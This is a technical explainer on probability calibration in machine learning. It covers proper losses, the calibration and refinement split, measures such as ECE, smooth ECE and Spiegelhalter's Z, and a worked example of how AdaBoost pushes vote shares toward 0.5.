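Buja and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose a loss that suits the decision. They first recreated an artificial problem by Hand and Vinciotti, in which 4,000 points lie on a square and the probability rises with the angle around one corner. The points above a given threshold lie on one side of a straight line through that corner. The lines for different thresholds have different slopes, but a single linear model can only draw parallel lines. Log loss produced a line for the threshold 0.3 that was nearly parallel to the line for 0.5. A loss with its weight concentrated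 around 0.3 produced a line close to the true one.

They then fitted linear models to medical records of diabetes, using 400 random splits into training and test data. A loss that put more weight on high probabilities clearly reduced the penalty for wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.95. The gain at 0.90 was borderline, and the results at 0.5 were slightly worse than with log loss.

Squared error applied directly to an unlimited score, as (1 − yF)², also penalizes scores that overshoot the correct label. The best score is 2p − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, and a positive case with a score of 3 has the same loss as one with a score of −1. Friedman and colleagues describe cases like the one scoring 3 as "too correct". Mey and Loog give an example with three points, at −1, 0 and 3, whose true probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 1. The line 2x − 1/3 gives all three exactly if scores below −1 count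 as probability 0 and scores above 1 count as probability 1. Because that line overshoots, minimizing squared error produces a flatter one, with probabilities of about 0.04, 0.28 and 1. A sigmoid avoids this problem by keeping every prediction between 0 and 1.

Limiting the size of a model's score can make its predicted probabilities too close to 0.5, under either exponential loss or log loss. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) works out the best achievable exponential loss for linear models with bounded coefficients. The ideal score under exponential loss is half the log-odds, and if the model can't reach it, the best available score is the bound itself. For example, if scores cannot exceed 1, exponential loss with its matching link can give no probability above 0.88, even to cases with a true probability of 0.99. Log loss with the same bound can give none above 0.73.

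### Unlimited data and finite samples

The minimisers above are for the whole population of cases. Training uses a sample, so the observed proportion of positives replaces p. If the true probability is 0.8, the observed proportion in the group of 100 cases has a standard error of only 0.04. But in a leaf with five cases, all five will be positive with probability 0.8⁵, or about one time in three. Squared error is then lowest at a prediction of 1, and no finite score minimises log loss or exponential loss, because each keeps falling as the score increases.

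This can happen to a whole model as well as to a single leaf. In *Convex Risk Minimization and Conditional Probability Estimation*, Telgarsky, Dudík and Schapire (2015) note that boosting typically has no best set of weights, only a sequence of ever larger ones, but prove that the predicted probabilities can still converge. With exponential or log loss, any sequence of weighted sums whose population loss approaches the lowest possible value converges to the same probability model, even if the family of weighted sums does not contain the true model. For training on a sample, they prove convergence to that same model as the data increase, but only when the number of simple classifiers to combine is finite.

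Mey and Loog show that the squared error in a predicted probability is at most half the excess log loss, the amount by which the expected log loss exceeds its minimum. If a model's average log loss over the population is 0.02 above the minimum, its probabilities have a typical (root-mean-square) error of at most 0.1, and at most a quarter of cases can be off by more than 0.2. When the loss is squared error, the excess loss equals the squared error in the probability.

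These guarantees apply to the loss on new cases. A low training loss ensures a low loss on new cases only if the family of models is simple enough for the amount of data. A network or a long run of boosting that can fit every training label may have almost no training loss and still have a large excess loss on new cases. During such training, the proper loss rewards predictions near 0 and 1 because they match the training labels.

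*Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) points out that logistic regression, though simple, is biased in finite samples even when it is correctly specified. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training cases, but is larger when one class is rare. A model trained on 10,000 loans with 20 defaults can therefore give less reliable probabilities than the number of loans suggests.

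## Why sharper predictions are not better calibrated, and how calibration is measured

Moving predictions toward 0 and 1 can lower the training loss but raise the loss on new cases. A proper loss is the sum of two errors. The first measures how far the predicted values are from the observed frequencies, and the second measures how poorly the predictions separate the cases. Exaggerating the predictions affects only the first error.

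### One loss, two errors

Take all the cases that receive the same prediction q, and let c be the fraction of them that turn out positive. Their average squared error is

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c)

Averaging over all the predictions a model makes gives

squared error = average of (q − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

The average of (q − c)² is the *calibration error*, which is zero when every prediction equals the observed frequency. The average of c(1 − c) is the *refinement error*. It does not contain q, so it depends only on how the predictions group the cases. It is zero when every group is entirely positive or entirely negative, and largest when every group has the base rate.

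*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) explains that every proper loss splits in this way and credits the general result to Bröcker (2009). For log loss, a group's calibration error is c log(c/q) + (1 − c) log((1 − c)/(1 − q)), and its refinement error is −c log c − (1 − c) log(1 − c).

Suppose the cases form two groups of equal size, with 90% positives in one and 10% in the other. Four classifiers give them these predictions:

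| Predictions | Calibration error | Refinement error | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.551 |
| 0.5 for all | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The classifiers in the top three rows rank the cases identically and have the same refinement error. The sharpest, which predicts 0.99 and 0.01, is overconfident, and the one that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 is underconfident. The constant prediction of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish between cases.

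Even predictions of exactly 1 and 0 would have a squared error of only 0.100 here. Predictions of 0.999 and 0.001 would have a log loss of 0.692, about as bad as the constant prediction.

Refinement error differs slightly from a measure of ranking, because it stays the same when the ranking is reversed. If a classifier gave 0.1 to the mostly positive group and 0.9 to the other, its squared error would rise to 0.730, but its refinement error would still be 0.090, because swapping the two values would repair the predictions. Berta and colleagues prove more generally that the refinement error is the lowest loss that any relabelling of the predictions can reach, and that the calibration error is the amount by which the best relabelling lowers the loss. The best relabelling replaces each prediction with the observed frequency of positives among the cases that received it.

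Relabelling predictions leaves the refinement error unchanged if different predictions stay different, but merging them can increase it and never reduce it. If both 0.9 and 0.1 are replaced with 0.5, no later correction can tell the two groups apart. Berta and colleagues call the loss from giving unlike cases the same prediction *grouping loss*. If the cases within each group are alike, the refinement error of 0.250 for the constant prediction of 0.5 consists of 0.090 that no classifier could avoid and 0.160 of grouping loss.

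### Two meanings of "sharpness"

Sharpness in the sense used so far is the spread of the predictions themselves. Berta and colleagues use the word for the spread of the observed frequencies behind the predictions. Weather forecasters call this second quantity *resolution*, a name that avoids the confusion. Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, gives the forecasters' version of the split for squared error:

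squared error = calibration error − resolution + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Here ȳ is the base rate and resolution is the average of (c − ȳ)². Manokhin computes the terms from bins of predictions, so the formula is exact only if all predictions in a bin are equal. In the two-group example, ȳ(1 − ȳ) is 0.25 and the resolution is 0.16, so the refinement error is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09.

On the same scale, the predictions 0.99 and 0.01 have a spread of 0.240, 0.9 and 0.1 have a spread of 0.160, and 0.6 and 0.4 have a spread of 0.010, but the resolution is 0.160 for all three pairs. A developer can increase the spread by doubling every log-odds, whereas resolution increases only if the model separates cases it previously treated alike. Spread and resolution are guaranteed to be equal only when the model is calibrated, because each prediction then equals the frequency of the outcome among the cases that receive it.

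Minimising a proper loss can even trade some calibration for better resolution. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single attribute x. Half of the cases are negative, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when it is between −1 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1.

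Logistic regression can only fit a smooth curve to these steps. The curve with the lowest log loss has a log-odds of about 1.45x, so it gives a probability of 0.81 at x = 1, where the true share of positive cases jumps from half to all. This curve has a log loss of 0.424, of which 0.078 is calibration error. Logistic regression could also have predicted 0.5 everywhere, which is perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss of 0.693. Błasiok and colleagues use this example to dispute the claim in scikit-learn's user guide that logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions because it minimises log loss directly.

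They also give a condition under which the claim would hold. For a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its predictions lowers the expected loss. A decision tree meets this condition on its training data because relabelling its predictions only changes the values in its leaves, and training has already chosen the values that minimise the loss. Logistic regression can't set its predictions independently in this way, so it may not meet the condition.

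### The two errors reach their minimum at different times

Networks and boosted trees learn in many small steps, and training for too long can make them worse on new cases. Developers therefore often use *early stopping*, which means they hold back some *validation data*, measure the loss on it after each pass through the training data (an *epoch*), and keep the version with the lowest loss. Berta and colleagues show that the calibration error and the refinement error usually reach their minimum at different epochs. The version with the lowest total then comes from an epoch between the two, where neither error is at its minimum.

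In image classification, calibration error tends to start rising before refinement error does. Once a network separates the training classes well, more extreme predictions keep lowering the training loss, but they become overconfident on new cases, where the separation is less complete. Refinement error can keep falling during this time because the network may still be learning to tell difficult cases apart. The paper's main illustration shows this in a network trained on small photographs, without the usual penalty on large weights in order to exaggerate the effect.

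They also solve a simple case, in which each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points and the model is logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. The direction of the weight vector determines how well the scores separate the classes, and so the refinement error. Its length multiplies every log-odds, and so determines how extreme the predictions are. For any useful direction, exactly one length gives zero calibration error, but training doesn't force the weights to have that length. The penalty that gives the best direction generally doesn't give the right length.

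Which error reaches its minimum first during training depends on the data. It is the calibration error when most attributes are about equally informative, and the refinement error when a few informative attributes are hidden among many poor ones. Overconfidence late in training is therefore common but not inevitable.

Because calibration error can be corrected after training, Berta and colleagues propose choosing the epoch by refinement error alone. They cannot observe refinement error directly, so after each epoch they estimate it by fitting temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction, to the validation predictions and recording the loss that remains. They keep the model from the epoch where this loss is lowest.

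They tested the idea with two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet, on three datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains images of house numbers. They trained each network ten times for 300 epochs, with a tenth of the training images held back for validation. The table gives the average log loss on the test images. Both columns include the final correction, so only the choice of epoch differs.

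| Network and images | Epoch with lowest validation loss | Epoch with lowest estimated refinement error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The gain is about 3% on CIFAR-100, well outside the reported uncertainty, and close to zero on SVHN. The gain also depends on the measure. On CIFAR-100 the squared error and the accuracy hardly changed, while on CIFAR-10 the accuracy of ResNet-18 rose from 94.6% to 95.1%. Choosing the epoch by squared error did just as well on CIFAR-10 and doesn't require fitting a correction at every epoch.

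Berta and colleagues repeated the comparison on 196 tabular data sets, with XGBoost and two kinds of network. On the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 cases, choosing by estimated refinement error helped more often than not. Results on the smaller ones were noisy, since the correction can overfit when there are few validation cases. On average, training stopped earliest with plain log loss and later with log loss after correction, and the order was much the same for all three kinds of model.

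### Expected calibration error, step by step

The most widely used measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It condenses a reliability diagram into one number:

1. Sort the test cases into bins by predicted probability.
2. In each bin, compute the average prediction and the fraction of positives.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two.
4. Average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the cases.

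The bins can have equal widths, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or hold equal numbers of cases. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes both.

Burakov's credit portfolio can serve as an example if each of its five rating bands counts as a bin. Averaging the gaps between predicted and observed default rates over all 115 borrowers gives

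(24 × 0.05 + 36 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.10)/115 = 0.04

The predictions therefore miss the observed rates by four percentage points on average. These gaps contribute only about 0.002 of the model's total squared error of 0.131, so nearly all of its loss is refinement error.

ECE doesn't measure refinement, so a model can score well on it by predicting the base rate for everyone. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) ranked 21 classifiers on an index derived from ECE, and this constant prediction came first, with an average rank of 3.16.

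### What goes wrong with the bins

ECE also measures calibration itself badly when bins hold few cases. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and a bin holds 25 cases, each with a true probability of 0.5. The fraction of positives in that bin has a standard error of 0.1 and differs from 0.5 by about 0.08 on average. Because ECE uses absolute values, gaps in different bins can't cancel, so the model would have an expected ECE of about 0.08 if all its bins were like this one. With 100 cases per bin, the expected ECE falls to 0.04, and with 2,500 it falls to 0.008.

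The noise is smaller near the ends of the scale. For 25 cases with a true probability of 0.99, the average gap is only about 0.016. So on a small test set, a perfectly calibrated model with predictions near 0.5 will have about five times the ECE of one with predictions near 0.99. Any comparison of ECE between two such models has to allow for this.

Wider bins reduce the noise but can hide errors. Suppose a bin runs from 0.5 to 1, and the model predicts 0.6 for half of its cases and 0.9 for the other half. If 90% of the first half and 60% of the second half are positive, the average prediction and the fraction of positives are both 0.75. The bin then adds nothing to the ECE, although every prediction in it is off by 0.3.

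Binned estimates can thus be too high or too low. Berta and colleagues cite *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs and colleagues, 2022) among the papers that established this bias.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of ECE that rounds each prediction down to a multiple of 1/m. Rounding adds an error of order 1/m, and sampling adds one of order √(m/T) for T test cases. In theory, the best compromise is an m of about the cube root of T, which balances the two errors and leaves an error of order 1/m. For 1,000 cases that means about 10 bins and an error on the scale of 0.1, and for a million cases about 100 bins and 0.01.

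Removing the bins but keeping the same formula does not help. Most models rarely give two cases exactly the same prediction, so each case in a sample would form its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. If all the predictions lie between 1/3 and 2/3, every gap between prediction and observed frequency is at least 1/3, however well calibrated the model is and however large the sample is.

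Even with unlimited data, a small change in a model's predictions can also change the unbinned ECE a lot. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one always negative and the other always positive. A model that predicts 0.50 for both is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. If it instead predicts 0.49 for the negative kind and 0.51 for the positive kind, the ECE rises to 0.49, because each prediction is now compared with the outcomes of only one kind, where the frequency of positives is 0 or 1.

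The squared error falls only slightly, from 0.250 to 0.240, but it changes from being all refinement error to all calibration error, because relabelling the predictions could now get every case right. The split is exact, but a tiny change in the predictions can move almost the whole loss from one part to the other.

Binning doesn't fix this either, because the result depends on the number of bins. With ten equal-width bins, the boundary at 0.5 separates the two predictions and the ECE is 0.49, but with eleven, both predictions fall into the middle bin and the ECE is 0.

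### Distance from calibration and smooth ECE

A measure that changes gradually as the predictions change would avoid these jumps. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan, Hu and Nakkiran, 2022) proposes a standard for such measures. It defines the *distance from calibration* as the smallest average change that would make the predictions perfectly calibrated. For predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, this distance is at most 0.01, since moving both to 0.50 is enough. A measure is *consistent* if powers of this distance bound it from above and below. ECE and the usual binned measures are not consistent.

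One measure that passes is the *smooth calibration error*. It multiplies each case's outcome minus its prediction by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the prediction, then averages the products. The weights are chosen to make this average as large as possible. Gopalan and Hu show that with no further restriction on the weights, the result is the unbinned ECE. The smooth version also requires that the weights of two predictions differ by no more than the predictions do. For predictions of 0.49 and 0.51, the weights can therefore differ by only 0.02, and the error is 0.005 instead of 0.49.

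*Smooth ECE*, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, is closer to the familiar diagram. It replaces bins with a bell-shaped curve centred on each point of the scale, so that cases with nearby predictions count most and distant ones hardly at all. As Lane explains, it smooths the differences between outcome and prediction rather than the outcomes, and it reflects the curve at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside the scale. A search finds the curve width that equals the resulting error, so the user does not have to choose it.

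These measures do not always agree about which of two models is worse:

| Predictions | True rates | Unbinned ECE | Smooth calibration error | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.044 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.15 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1 and 0 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.06 |

The underconfident predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 are worse than the overconfident 0.99 and 0.01 by ECE, smooth ECE and squared error, but better by smooth calibration error. Because 0.6 and 0.4 are so close, their weights in smooth calibration error can differ by only 0.2, and the errors at the two predictions largely cancel. Their distance from calibration is also small, because moving both to 0.5 would calibrate them with a change of only 0.1, even though it would destroy all their information. Both measures can therefore be small for predictions near 0.5 even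 when a correction would greatly lower the loss.

The choice between ECE and smooth ECE may matter less in ordinary use. In the image tests of Berta and colleagues, the average ECE and smooth ECE never differed by more than 0.002. Smoothing also produces a reliability diagram with a continuous curve instead of points. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) drew both kinds of diagram for the same predictions and found that they mostly agreed.

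Neither kind of diagram shows how much resolution a model has lost. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that this made smooth ECE plots hard to use for comparing two correction methods, and recommended plotting sharpness alongside calibration.

### Spiegelhalter's Z

A test that David Spiegelhalter published in 1986 needs neither bins nor smoothing. If a prediction p is right, the expected squared error for that case is p(1 − p). The test asks whether the actual squared error is larger or smaller than these expected values allow. For an outcome y of 0 or 1, the difference for one case simplifies to (y − p)(1 − 2p). Adding up the differences and dividing by the standard deviation they would have if all the predictions were right gives

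Z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p))

For a calibrated model, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is evidence of miscalibration at the 5% level. Positive values mean that the predictions were too extreme, and negative values mean that they were not extreme enough. For example, with 100 cases in each of the two groups and exactly 90 positives in one and 10 in the other, predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 give a Z of 12.8, while predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 give −8.7.

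Errors can cancel out in Z. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 for one half of the cases and 0.2 for the other, and the true rates are 0.9 and 0.3. Every prediction is too low by 0.1. But the factor 1 − 2p is −0.6 for one half and 0.6 for the other, so the sum is zero on average. Predictions of exactly 0.5 have a factor of zero, so they do not affect Z.

When all the predictions are close to 0, as with a rare disease, Z is roughly a test of whether the average prediction matches the overall rate, because 1 − 2p is close to 1 for every case. Manokhin, who prefers Z to ECE because Z needs no bins, describes it as mainly such a test, but that is wrong when predictions fall on both sides of 0.5, as the example shows. Manokhin correctly notes that Z can also miss a model that is overconfident at the ends of the scale and underconfident in the middle, since the positive and negative terms can offset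 each other.

Z also depends on the number of cases, so it doesn't measure the size of an error. With four times as many cases and the same miscalibration, Z doubles, so large test sets produce large values even for errors that hardly matter. Like ECE, Z favours the constant prediction. Among Manokhin's 21 classifiers, the one that always predicted the base rate had the best average rank on the absolute value of Z.

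### The drop in loss after recalibration

The calibration error is the most that relabelling the predictions can lower a proper loss. We can estimate it by fitting a correction to the predictions on held-out data, applying it to the test cases and measuring how far the loss falls. For the credit model from *CredWise*, the correction lowered the squared error by 0.088, so at least that much of the error came from miscalibration.

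*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 pairs of models and data sets, uses this drop to compare correction methods. No correction can lower the refinement error, so a fall in the loss must come from better calibration. If a method raises the refinement error, the drop is smaller. In the two-group example, replacing the predictions 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the squared error by 0.090. Replacing both with 0.5 raises it by 0.070, but either replacement reduces the ECE from 0.30 to 0.

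In the benchmark, methods that sort predictions into bins and assign one value to each bin ranked well on ECE with 15 bins but often made the squared error worse. The benchmark therefore reports ECE only as a diagnostic and ranks methods by squared error. It uses squared error rather than log loss because a single confident mistake can make log loss infinite.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the correction. Temperature scaling for two classes multiplies every log-odds by the same number, so a prediction of 0.5 doesn't change. If a model predicts 0.5 for a group in which 80% of cases are positive, temperature scaling cannot reveal the error. A more flexible correction could, but it would need more data to avoid fitting noise.

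### What miscalibration costs a decision-maker

None of these measures directly gives the cost of acting on a wrong probability. In the earlier example, a missed default costs the lender four times as much as turning away a good customer, so the lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 0.2. If 90% of one group of applicants would default and 10% of the other, predictions of 0.99 and 0.01 lead the lender to refuse the risky group and lend to the safe one, as calibrated predictions would. With predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, the lender refuses everyone. If turning away a good customer costs 1, refusing an applicant in the safe group costs 0.9 on average, while lending would cost 0.4.

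With a threshold of 0.95, the overconfident model instead leads to the wrong decision, because the user acts on the 0.99 group although its true rate of 0.90 is below the threshold. The underconfident model leads to the right decision. How much a calibration error matters therefore depends on which decision thresholds lie between the predicted probability and the true rate.

In 2024 Hu and Wu proposed the *calibration decision loss*, a measure for a forecaster who does not know what decisions the predictions will be used for. It is the most payoff a user could lose by taking the predictions at face value instead of making the best possible use of them, over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that, for a given problem, this loss equals the gain in payoff from recalibrating the predictions. The part of the squared error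 that comes from miscalibration is therefore the decision loss for one particular problem, in which the payoff is 1 minus the squared error.

Gopalan and Hu report that the decision loss lies between the square of the unbinned ECE and twice the ECE, so an ECE of 0.05 is compatible with a loss of 0.10 or of about 0.0025. The loss is 0.10 when a model always predicts 0.50 and the true rate is 0.55, because someone whose threshold is exactly 0.50 may then choose wrongly every time. It is about 0.0025 when the predictions are spread over the whole scale and each is 0.05 too high. Whatever the threshold, only the few predictions just above it then lead to a wrong decision, and in those cases the right choice is only slightly better than the wrong one. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise calls ECE a loose upper bound on what a decision-maker can lose.

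The decision loss has the same main weakness as unbinned ECE, which is that even a perfectly calibrated model scores badly on a sample of distinct predictions. One remedy, used in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), is to define the loss by comparing the user only with people who reinterpret the predictions in certain chosen ways, such as those that preserve the predictions' order. But a loss restricted to order-preserving changes can miss errors that only other changes would fix.

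Bairaktari and colleagues keep all the reinterpretations but change how the user responds. Their measure randomly rounds each prediction to a neighbouring multiple of 1/m without changing its average. It then finds the threshold at which the rounded predictions do the most harm, ignoring errors small enough to come from rounding. The number of steps, m, is a power of two chosen to make the remaining error about equal to the step size, 1/m. A person who rounds the predictions the same way before acting loses at most four times the measured value, whatever the decision.

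They prove that the sampling error shrinks roughly as 1/√T, which for large enough T is much faster than the rate for binned or smooth ECE. But their bound for a perfectly calibrated model also contains the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million cases and, ignoring constants, cancels the advantage at that size. The case for using the measure on ordinary test sets therefore rests on their experiments, where its estimates varied less than those of the other measures in most settings. It also continued to track decision losses when the best repair changed the order of the predictions, whereas a measure restricted to order-preserving repairs did not.

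A lender with a single known threshold has less need of a worst-case guarantee. It can add up what its decisions at a threshold of 0.2 cost on past loans and check whether a different threshold on the same predictions would have cost less.

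## Why the votes of AdaBoost gather near 0.5

In the 2005 experiments, AdaBoost's vote shares moved toward 0.5 as boosting went on, for two reasons. During training, AdaBoost reweights the cases so that each new tree has to differ from the one before it, which splits the votes on cases that earlier trees agreed about. It then divides the score by the total weight of the votes to get the vote share, which discards the size of the score.

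### How one round works

AdaBoost keeps a weight for every training case. The weights start out equal and always add up to 1. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, set out the steps of each round:

1. Fit a tree to the weighted cases. Its vote h is +1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class.
2. Add up the weights of the cases that the tree gets wrong. This is the weighted error ε.
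3. Give the tree a vote weight of α = ½ log((1 − ε)/ε).
4. Multiply the weight of each misclassified case by exp(α) and the weight of every other case by exp(−α), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

A tree with a weighted error of 0.1 gets a vote weight of 1.10, one with an error of 0.4 gets 0.20, and one that does no better than chance gets 0. The score F of a case is the sum of the trees' votes, each multiplied by that tree's vote weight.

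The trees disagree because of step 4. Before rescaling, the misclassified cases have a total weight of ε exp(α) and the others have (1 − ε) exp(−α). Both totals equal √(ε(1 − ε)), so after rescaling the misclassified cases hold exactly half the weight. Under the new weights, the latest tree is no better than a coin toss, and the next tree can do better only by getting right some of the cases that the latest tree got wrong.

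Friedman and colleagues give a version of AdaBoost in which each tree's vote weight is twice as large and only the misclassified cases change weight before rescaling. The rescaled weights are the same, so the trees and vote shares are also the same, but every score doubles.

### Three rounds on five loan applicants

Suppose a lender has records of five past applicants, with three possible warning signs.

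| Applicant | Missed payment | High debt | New job | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | default |
| B | yes | no | yes | default |
| C | no | yes | yes | default |
| D | no | no | yes | repaid |
| E | no | yes | no | repaid |

AdaBoost can choose among three stumps, each of which predicts default when a particular sign is present. The missed-payment stump misclassifies C, the high-debt stump misclassifies B and E, and the new-job stump misclassifies A and D. In each round, AdaBoost picks the stump with the lowest weighted error.

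| Round | Weight of A | B | C | D | E | Stump | Weighted error | Vote weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | Missed payment | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.125 | High debt | 0.250 | 0.549 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.250 | New job | 0.167 | 0.805 |

In round 2, the high-debt and new-job stumps tie for the lowest error, and the table uses the high-debt stump. By round 3, A and D have so little weight that a stump that misclassifies both has the lowest error.

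For applicant A, the first two stumps vote for default and the third votes against, so A's score is 0.693 + 0.549 − 0.805 = 0.438. The three vote weights add up to 2.047, so the vote share for default is (0.693 + 0.549)/2.047 = 0.61.

| Applicant | Outcome | Vote share after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Score after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | default | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.438 |
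| B | default | 1 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.949 |
| C | default | 0 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.661 |
| D | repaid | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | −0.438 |
| E | repaid | 0 | 0.44 | 0.27 | −0.949 |

After one round, every vote share is 0 or 1 and the prediction for C is wrong. After three rounds, all five predictions are on the correct side of 0.5, but they all lie between 0.27 and 0.73. The third stump raised C from 0.44 to 0.66 but lowered A from 1 to 0.61.

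### What the vote share leaves out

Let s be the vote share for the positive class. The remaining share, 1 − s, went to the negative class, so the difference between the two is

m = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

which gives

s = (1 + m)/2

The number m, the *signed margin*, is the score divided by the total vote weight, and it runs from −1 to 1. The margin itself is the share of correct votes minus the share of wrong ones, and m equals the margin for a positive case but has the opposite sign for a negative case. Applicant A has a signed margin of 0.438/2.047 = 0.21 and a vote share of (1 + 0.21)/2 = 0.61.

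Dividing by the total vote weight makes a large difference after many rounds. If AdaBoost continues with the five applicants, it soon settles into a rotation of the three stumps, each with a weighted error of about 0.19 and a vote weight of about 0.72. Each applicant then gets two correct votes for every wrong one. The vote share approaches 2/3 for the three who defaulted and 1/3 for the two who repaid, while the scores keep moving away from 0. After 300 rounds, they are about 72 for the defaulters and −72 for the others.

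Exponential loss is lowest when the score is half the log-odds, so a score of 72 means near certainty and a score of 0.66 means a probability of 0.79. Applicant C has a score of 0.66 after three rounds and 72 after 300, but the vote share is about 0.66 or 0.67 both times, so it can't show the near certainty. Whether that near certainty is justified is a separate question, which depends on what happens when the same trees' scores are read as log-odds.

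### How reweighting evens out the margins

Each round multiplies a case's weight by exp(α) or exp(−α), so after many rounds the weight is proportional to exp(−yF), the exponential loss of that case. If A is the total vote weight, this loss equals exp(−A × margin). As A grows, small differences in margin have a larger effect on the weights.

Suppose 1,000 trees each had a weighted error of 0.4. The total vote weight is then about 203, and a case whose margin is 0.05 below another's has about 25,000 times the weight. If the next tree classifies the cases with the smallest margins correctly, it can misclassify thousands of the cases with larger margins and add almost nothing to its weighted error. Each time this happens, the smallest margins rise a little and some of the larger ones fall.

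Schapire and colleagues measured how boosting changes margins in an experiment on recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet. With more than two classes, the margin is the vote share of the correct class minus the largest share of any wrong one. After five rounds of boosting full decision trees, the combined vote classified every training case correctly, but 7.7% of the cases had a margin below 0.5. After 100 rounds, no case had a margin that low. The largest margins had also fallen well below 1, which Schapire and colleagues attribute to how strongly boosting raises the small ones.

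They also ran bagging, which does not reweight hard cases, with the same kind of tree. On their data sets, as many as half of the training cases still had a margin of 1 after 1,000 bagged trees. Taking a vote share therefore does not by itself pull predictions far from 0 and 1. This helps explain why the bagged trees in the 2005 comparison were mostly well calibrated.

Leo Breiman, the inventor of bagging, reported a stronger finding in a published comment on the paper by Friedman and colleagues. For each training case, he computed the weighted proportion of AdaBoost's trees that misclassified it. This proportion was nearly the same for all the cases in every data set he had examined by then. "AdaBoost is an equalizer," he wrote, and he withdrew the usual account that AdaBoost concentrates on the hard cases and ignores the easy ones.

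Breiman measured the share of wrong votes. If it were exactly 0.3 for every training case, all the positives would have a vote share of 0.7 and all the negatives 0.3. The histogram would have one spike on each side of 0.5 and nothing near 0 or 1. The test-set histograms for COV_TYPE showed a blurred version of this pattern.

Breiman tested whether AdaBoost is accurate because it equalises the misclassification proportions. He wrote another algorithm that directly made the proportions as equal as possible, and over 50 random splits of each data set, its test error was always close to AdaBoost's. He could not explain why equal proportions should lead to few errors. Schapire and colleagues had proposed that large margins on the training cases explain AdaBoost's accuracy on new ones, and Breiman had published evidence against that explanation. The effect on the vote shares is the same whoever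 is right about accuracy.

### A ceiling on the smallest margin

The trees limit how high the smallest margin can go. Suppose someone weights the training cases to make the trees perform as badly as possible, and with these weights even the best available tree errs on 40% of the weight. Every tree is then right on at most 60% of it.

In any weighted vote of these trees, each case has a share of correct votes. The average of these shares over the cases, using the same unfavourable weights, is an average of the individual trees' accuracies, so it is at most 0.6. At least one training case must be at or below this average. No more than 60% of the votes on that case are correct, so its margin is at most 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This limit holds whichever loss is used to choose the vote weights.

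Some vote also reaches this ceiling by giving every training case a margin of at least 0.2. *The Dynamics of AdaBoost* (Rudin, Daubechies and Schapire, 2004) derives this from von Neumann's min-max theorem for two-player games, with one player choosing the weights of the cases and the other the weights of the trees. In such a vote, every case with positive weight in the unfavourable weighting has a margin of exactly 0.2, because otherwise the weighted average would exceed the ceiling. Only cases with zero weight can have larger margins.

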